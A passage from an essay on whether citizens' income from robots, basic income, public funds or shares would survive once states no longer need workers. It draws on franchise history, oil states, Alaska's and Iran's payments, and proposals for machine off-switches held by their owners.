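A robot's owner and the recipient of a basic income might get the same amount of money without working for it. In Russell's England, landowners lived on rent without embarrassment, while people on relief had to justify their own unearned money to officials who inspected their household income.

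Distributists would expect the machine's owner to feel more independent and so behave better. Inheritance gives a partial test, since heirs live on property they own. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen (1993) found that single Americans who inherited about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who inherited less than $25,000. Owning the source of their income evidently doesn't keep people at work. The study did not measure whether the heirs felt more dignified.

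There is some evidence that the reason given for a payment affects how people feel about it. Catherine Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave small cash payments to 565 people in poor districts of Nairobi and varied only the message that came with the money. People told that it would help them pursue their own goals or support their community felt more capable, and chose to watch more videos about business skills, than people told that it was meant to relieve poverty. The researchers measured these responses straight away, so the effect may not have lasted. But it suggests that a state could cheaply reduce the stigma of a payment by describing it more respectfully, without giving people machines.

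Some communities already pay their members a dividend from property they own in common. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares its casino profits with its members, and Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) found that the payments did not reduce parents' work. Children in the poorest families completed about one more year of education by age 21. In Alaska, the dividend comes from a public fund. Jones and Marinescu cite a 2017 survey in which 55 percent of those who answered said it had no effect on their willingness to work, 21 percent reported a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one. Some people may have been reluctant to admit that the money made them less willing to work. Few Alaskans seem to regard the dividend as a handout, though they receive it from the state, which has cut it when money was short.

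These comparisons all involve different people, places or sums. A proper test would give some households a machine that earned an income without their help, and others the same income from the government. Nobody appears to have run one. If owning a machine did make people feel better, it would probably be partly because it gave them decisions to make and something to look after. A robot that found its own work and arranged its own repairs would give its owner very little to do.

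## Would the arrangement survive once workers are not needed?

Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and sometimes fight, which gives them practical reasons to respect ordinary people's property and keep paying their benefits. Machines could remove those reasons. The outcome would then depend partly on why ordinary people gained a say in government.

### Why the rich shared power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them because they feared revolution. Britain's parliament widened the vote in 1832 after two decades of riots, and again in 1867, a year after crowds rioted in Hyde Park. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent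 in 1927.

The elite could have paid the rioters to go home, but the rioters had little reason to believe the payments would last. Suppose the rich can afford to pay each poor family $1,000 a year, and the poor are organised enough to threaten a revolt in one year out of ten. The rich pay only in that year, so their promise is worth about $100 a year on average. The vote is worth $1,000 every year, because a poor majority can set the tax itself. If the poor could threaten a revolt in nine years out of ten, the promise would be worth $900 a year and the rich might keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, with Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state decades before it got full democracy. They later corrected the formal statement of this result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses, so the general reasoning is more reliable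 than the exact conditions.

Aidt's *Workers of the world, unite!* tests whether the threat of revolution led European countries to widen voting rights between 1820 and 1938, using unrest in neighbouring countries as a sign of how frightened rulers were. The results support that explanation, and give some support to war as another cause.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) puts more weight on the need for soldiers and educated workers. Rulers who needed mass armies gave political rights to the men they conscripted, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Industry needed educated workers, which made public schools attractive to the rich. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic.

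Both accounts lead to the same worry. According to Trammell and Patel, Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that if AI takes away most people's economic power, they will lose their political power too.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed this worry in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten whoever is in charge, by voting or revolting. A government that builds a school gets some of the money back when the pupils grow up and pay taxes, but the school would only be an expense if AI did all the work.

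Governments would then get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies, as some governments now do from oil. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken governments' reasons to care for citizens more than oil has, because oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, and oil eventually runs out.

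Their remedy is to spread AI widely. They want tools that make people more productive, cheap open models, home computers that can run them and, eventually, an AI agent for each person, trained to follow that person's judgement. The agent would earn money for its owner, and the state would tax the owner. A government that relied on taxes from millions of people would have a reason to keep them prosperous.

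This gives personal machines a political purpose separate from how much they earn. But it works only while an agent earns more with its owner than without her. Otherwise, the government could tax the agent directly, or let one company run all the agents, and lose nothing. Drago and Laine concede that keeping people useful is not a permanent solution. They also want stronger democratic institutions, a ban on AI systems owning assets, a public fund with stakes in automated companies and constitutional guarantees of basic needs.

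### Rights that outlived their reasons

The support that rich countries give to old and disabled people, which Trammell and Ho see as a hopeful sign, probably depends partly on votes. Children can't vote, and a 2009 Brookings Institution estimate put American public spending per child at less than half the spending per older person, even though children are future workers and most retired people are not.

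People have also kept their rights after one of the reasons for granting them disappeared. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither then took away anyone's vote. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the 1950s and about a tenth do now, but spending on public pensions and health care has grown. Both countries still needed workers and taxpayers, so their experience doesn't show that rights would survive if every reason for granting them disappeared.

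Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't settle this, because it assumes that elites can never take back the vote. They justify the assumption by saying that excluding people from voting is difficult once they have formed political parties. A government with obedient robot soldiers might find it much easier.

Trammell and Ho describe how taxes on the rich could last without a threat from the poor. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces courts funded by other rich people's taxes, so each pays because the rest do. Trammell and Ho concede that people might want a firmer guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy, since a shock or a new bargain could upset it.

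Scott Alexander is more hopeful in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to an earlier essay by Laine. He thinks elected governments will quite likely survive and tax the largest fortunes. Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs investment may have less patience with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Trammell and Patel add that people regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, which should make it easier to tax.

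Alexander thinks a lot depends on whom AI systems obey. He suggests that the US government ask AI companies whether their models are told to put the company or the government first if the two conflict. A model that obeyed the government would make it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for a president to do so.

### States that do not need their taxpayers

Some oil-rich governments already pay most of their bills without taxing their citizens' work. Ross (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A common explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy off opponents with jobs and services. In an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia,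 those put in the position of taxpayers monitored officials more closely, while those who received a windfall did not.

Sceptics such as Haber and Menaldo point out that a country's level of democracy doesn't rise and fall with its oil income. Ross replies that a few good years matter less than decades of high income, and that the link between oil and dictatorship appears only after the 1970s. Until 1979, dictatorships with oil were as likely as others to become democratic. Afterwards, dictatorships without oil were almost three times as likely to become democratic as those with it.

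The change came after governments nationalised their oil industries. Until then, much of the profit had gone to foreign companies. Research on five former Soviet countries likewise found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. This counts against having the state own all the robots, even if it promises everyone an equal payment. It is weaker evidence for spreading ownership among citizens, because the owners before nationalisation were mostly foreign firms.

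Oil's effect on existing democracies is less clear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, and others find no effect. It may help rich democracies with strong institutions while harming poorer ones. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and independent courts. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes that fund much of their government, so Norway's experience doesn't yet show what a state does when it could manage without its citizens' work and taxes.

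The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little power. Kuwait had the region's strongest elected parliament until the emir suspended it in May 2024. Since then the government has withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people, and most benefits depend on being a citizen. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about nine in ten residents are foreigners who never had a claim to citizens' benefits. A government could keep its promise of an equal dividend for every citizen and still leave out most of the population.

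Dictators also differ in how much they share. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Drago and Laine quote figures from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog showing that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had fought a long rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that this generosity is safe, because a ruler can withdraw it when the threat of revolt passes, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could end that threat for good.

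### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is a democracy with a public fund that pays people directly, so it is a better test of a dividend than any monarchy. State law sets the dividend by a formula, at roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings over the previous five years. The state followed the formula until 2016, when oil prices had fallen and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money. The next year, the state supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the money annually, regardless of the formula. According to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024), lawmakers have set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017.

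| Year | Paid to each Alaskan | Of which energy payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | |
| 2016 | $1,022 | |
| 2017 | $1,100 | |
| 2018 | $1,600 | |
| 2019 | $1,606 | |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2021 | $1,114 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The governor's 2025 budget followed the formula and proposed about $3,900 a person, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. The dividend stayed at $1,000 in 2026, and the Juneau Independent (2026) reports that an extra $200 came from high oil prices during the Iran war.

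The fund could easily pay a larger dividend. It holds $83 billion, so a 5 percent payout would provide about $4.2 billion a year, and the 2025 dividend cost $685 million, about a sixth of that. Most of the rest goes to public services. The fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Alaska has no state income tax, so lawmakers who are short of money must choose between cutting the dividend, cutting services and introducing a tax. A $1,000 cut to the dividend costs a family of four $4,000 whether the family is rich or poor, so the cut falls hardest on poor families.

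Alaskans defended their payments for a time. In a non-binding vote in 1999, more than four in five voters opposed using the fund's earnings for government spending. Voters may still have some influence, since the Juneau Empire notes that dividends have been larger in election years since 2020. The dividend has never disappeared, and nobody has emptied the fund, because the state constitution protects its capital, though not its earnings.

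If everyone in a democracy depended on the fund, voters would probably fight harder for the payments than Alaskans have. Most Alaskans live on wages, and some may think the money is better spent on schools and roads. But Alaska's history shows that a formula in ordinary law is a weak guarantee. A constitutional amendment would be stronger, though it would also stop a future government from cutting payments for good reasons.

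### Iran's shrinking payments

Iran cut its payments to the public without voting to do so. In December 2010 the government raised the prices of fuel, bread and other subsidised goods, and began to pay almost everyone 455,000 rials a month. The payments, each worth about $45 at the exchange rate of the time, added more than a quarter to the median household's income.

The government then left the payment at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. Prices rose at least sevenfold by 2021, so the money bought a seventh or less of what it had at first. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments for most households when it ended a subsidy on imported food, but households could not count on those keeping up with prices either.

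Inflation can reduce the value of a payment without the government announcing a cut. A legislature that wanted to halve Alaska's dividend had to do it in public, and Alaskans could see the result in their bank accounts. If prices rise 20 percent a year, a fixed payment loses half its value in under four years, and officials can truthfully say they haven't changed the amount. Linking the payment to capital income, as Growiec and colleagues recommend, would protect it from inflation as long as the government kept the link.

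### What ownership adds

Each arrangement has its own weak point.

| Arrangement | An easy way to undo it | Who could do it | What people would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Let inflation shrink it, or exclude some people | The government | Their savings |
| Public fund | Spend the returns on something else | The legislature | Whatever services the money pays for |
| Personal shares | Issue new shares to insiders, or stop paying dividends | Company managers | A smaller claim and perhaps a lawsuit |
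| Personal machine | Cut off its power, software or spare parts | A utility, its maker or the government | An idle machine |

Politicians can take a fund's capital as well as its returns if the law allows it. Ireland set up a reserve fund in 2001 to help pay for future pensions, and from 2009 the government put about €20 billion of it into rescuing two banks. The rescue may have been necessary, but that money was no longer available for pensions.

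Shares in personal accounts are harder to take openly, but they can be diluted. Suppose the public owns 50 of a company's 100 shares and so receives $5 billion of the $10 billion it pays in dividends. If the managers issue 100 new shares to the founders for nothing, the public keeps all of its shares but receives only $2.5 billion. Many countries give existing shareholders the first right to buy new shares. This right doesn't help people who live on their dividends and can't afford to buy more shares, unless they can sell it.

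Small shareholders have an interest in common with powerful investors. A court that let managers cheat a pensioner would also weaken the rights of the billionaires and foreign funds that own the same kind of share. People who receive a basic income have no such allies, because those who pay for it gain when it is cut. This may be the best political argument for giving people shares instead of cash, but shares protect them only if the law treats all owners alike.

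Governments have got round this by singling out one kind of account. In 2008 Argentina took over its workers' private pension accounts, which held more than $20 billion, and promised the workers state pensions in exchange. Two years later, Hungary told workers that they would lose their future state pension rights unless they gave up their private accounts, and nearly all of them did. Both governments needed money and did not oppose private property in general. A government would find it harder to single out accounts held in the same funds as everyone else's than special accounts it had set up itself.

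A machine at home may be less secure than it looks, even if officials would have to come and get it. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to sell most of their gold to the government at $20.67 an ounce, and within a year the official price was $35. Gold is much easier to hide than a robot, which has to recharge every few hours. If manufacturers could lock robots remotely, a government could disable millions of them without collecting any.

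A household could defend itself better with solar panels, spare parts and a robot that runs on its own computer, because police officers would then have to visit every house, which is slow and unpopular work. Robot police would make the visits cheaper and would not refuse orders. The household's equipment would also cost more than the robot alone, and for most households it would secure some housework and food but very little income.

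People can sometimes keep their property without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that South Korea and Taiwan gave land to tenant farmers partly because they feared communist revolts. Neither country became democratic until decades later, but the farmers kept their land. Those governments still needed farmers to grow rice and their sons to serve in the army, so the case doesn't show whether a ruler would respect the property of people he didn't need.

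### Off switches instead of strikes

Trammell and Patel answer the argument about lost bargaining power by distinguishing the power workers have because production needs them from the power people can have because they are able to cause damage. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now often comes from the gym. Society could likewise deliberately give people a power that jobs once gave them, large enough that rulers have to listen but too small to bring down the economy.

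Trammell and Ho's proposal for machines that their citizen-owners can switch off would be one way to do this. Suppose the switches cover machines that produce 20 percent of national income, and one owner in four uses hers. Output would fall by 5 percent, or $1.6 trillion a year in today's American economy. But in an automated economy that grew 12 percent a year, the owners of other machines could make up the loss in about five months by building more. Stopping power stations or chip factories would hurt them for longer, because many other machines depend on these plants, but it would also hurt everyone else, and a mistake could kill people.

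Strikes are hard to organise because each striker loses pay while everyone shares the gains. Unions deal with this problem through strike funds, picket lines and friendships at work. Acemoglu and Robinson leave it out of their model by treating the poor as a single player. People who lived on dividends and had never worked together might find organising much harder, though a rule that paused the machines automatically after a large enough vote would help. The vote would have to run on a system that the government could not shut down.

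On the other hand, a switch is always available, whereas the poor can seldom credibly threaten a revolution. In the earlier example, a promise of payments was worth far more when the threat existed in nine years out of ten. A switch that worked every day might therefore make the rich keep paying even if votes no longer counted.

This advantage disappears if the government can disconnect the switches. A government that planned to stop the payments would disconnect the switches first, perhaps in the name of safety, so people would have to use them while they were still being paid, and many would hesitate.

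The historical evidence is only somewhat encouraging. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but von Knebel cites an assessment that it took NATO air power to bring down its dictator, Muammar al-Qaddafi. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* describes work by Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender, who argue that importing modern weapons before having a modern economy helps a country's rulers resist demands for democracy.

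The closest thing to a mass use of off switches may be how Soviet peasants responded when Stalin forced them into collective farms. Many killed their animals rather than hand them over, and the number of cattle fell from about 70 million in 1928 to under 40 million in 1933. In March 1930 Stalin paused the campaign, and more than half of the households that had joined collectives soon left them. He resumed it within a year and defeated the peasants, even though the government needed their grain. Millions died in the famine that followed.

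Switches would probably be more useful in a country with working courts and divided armed forces, where disruption could give judges, officers and voters time to resist a takeover. The country would have to install them, and write any income guarantee into its constitution, while its people still had other ways to insist on these measures. Alaskans protected their fund's capital in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline, and that protection has lasted while other parts of the arrangement have not.
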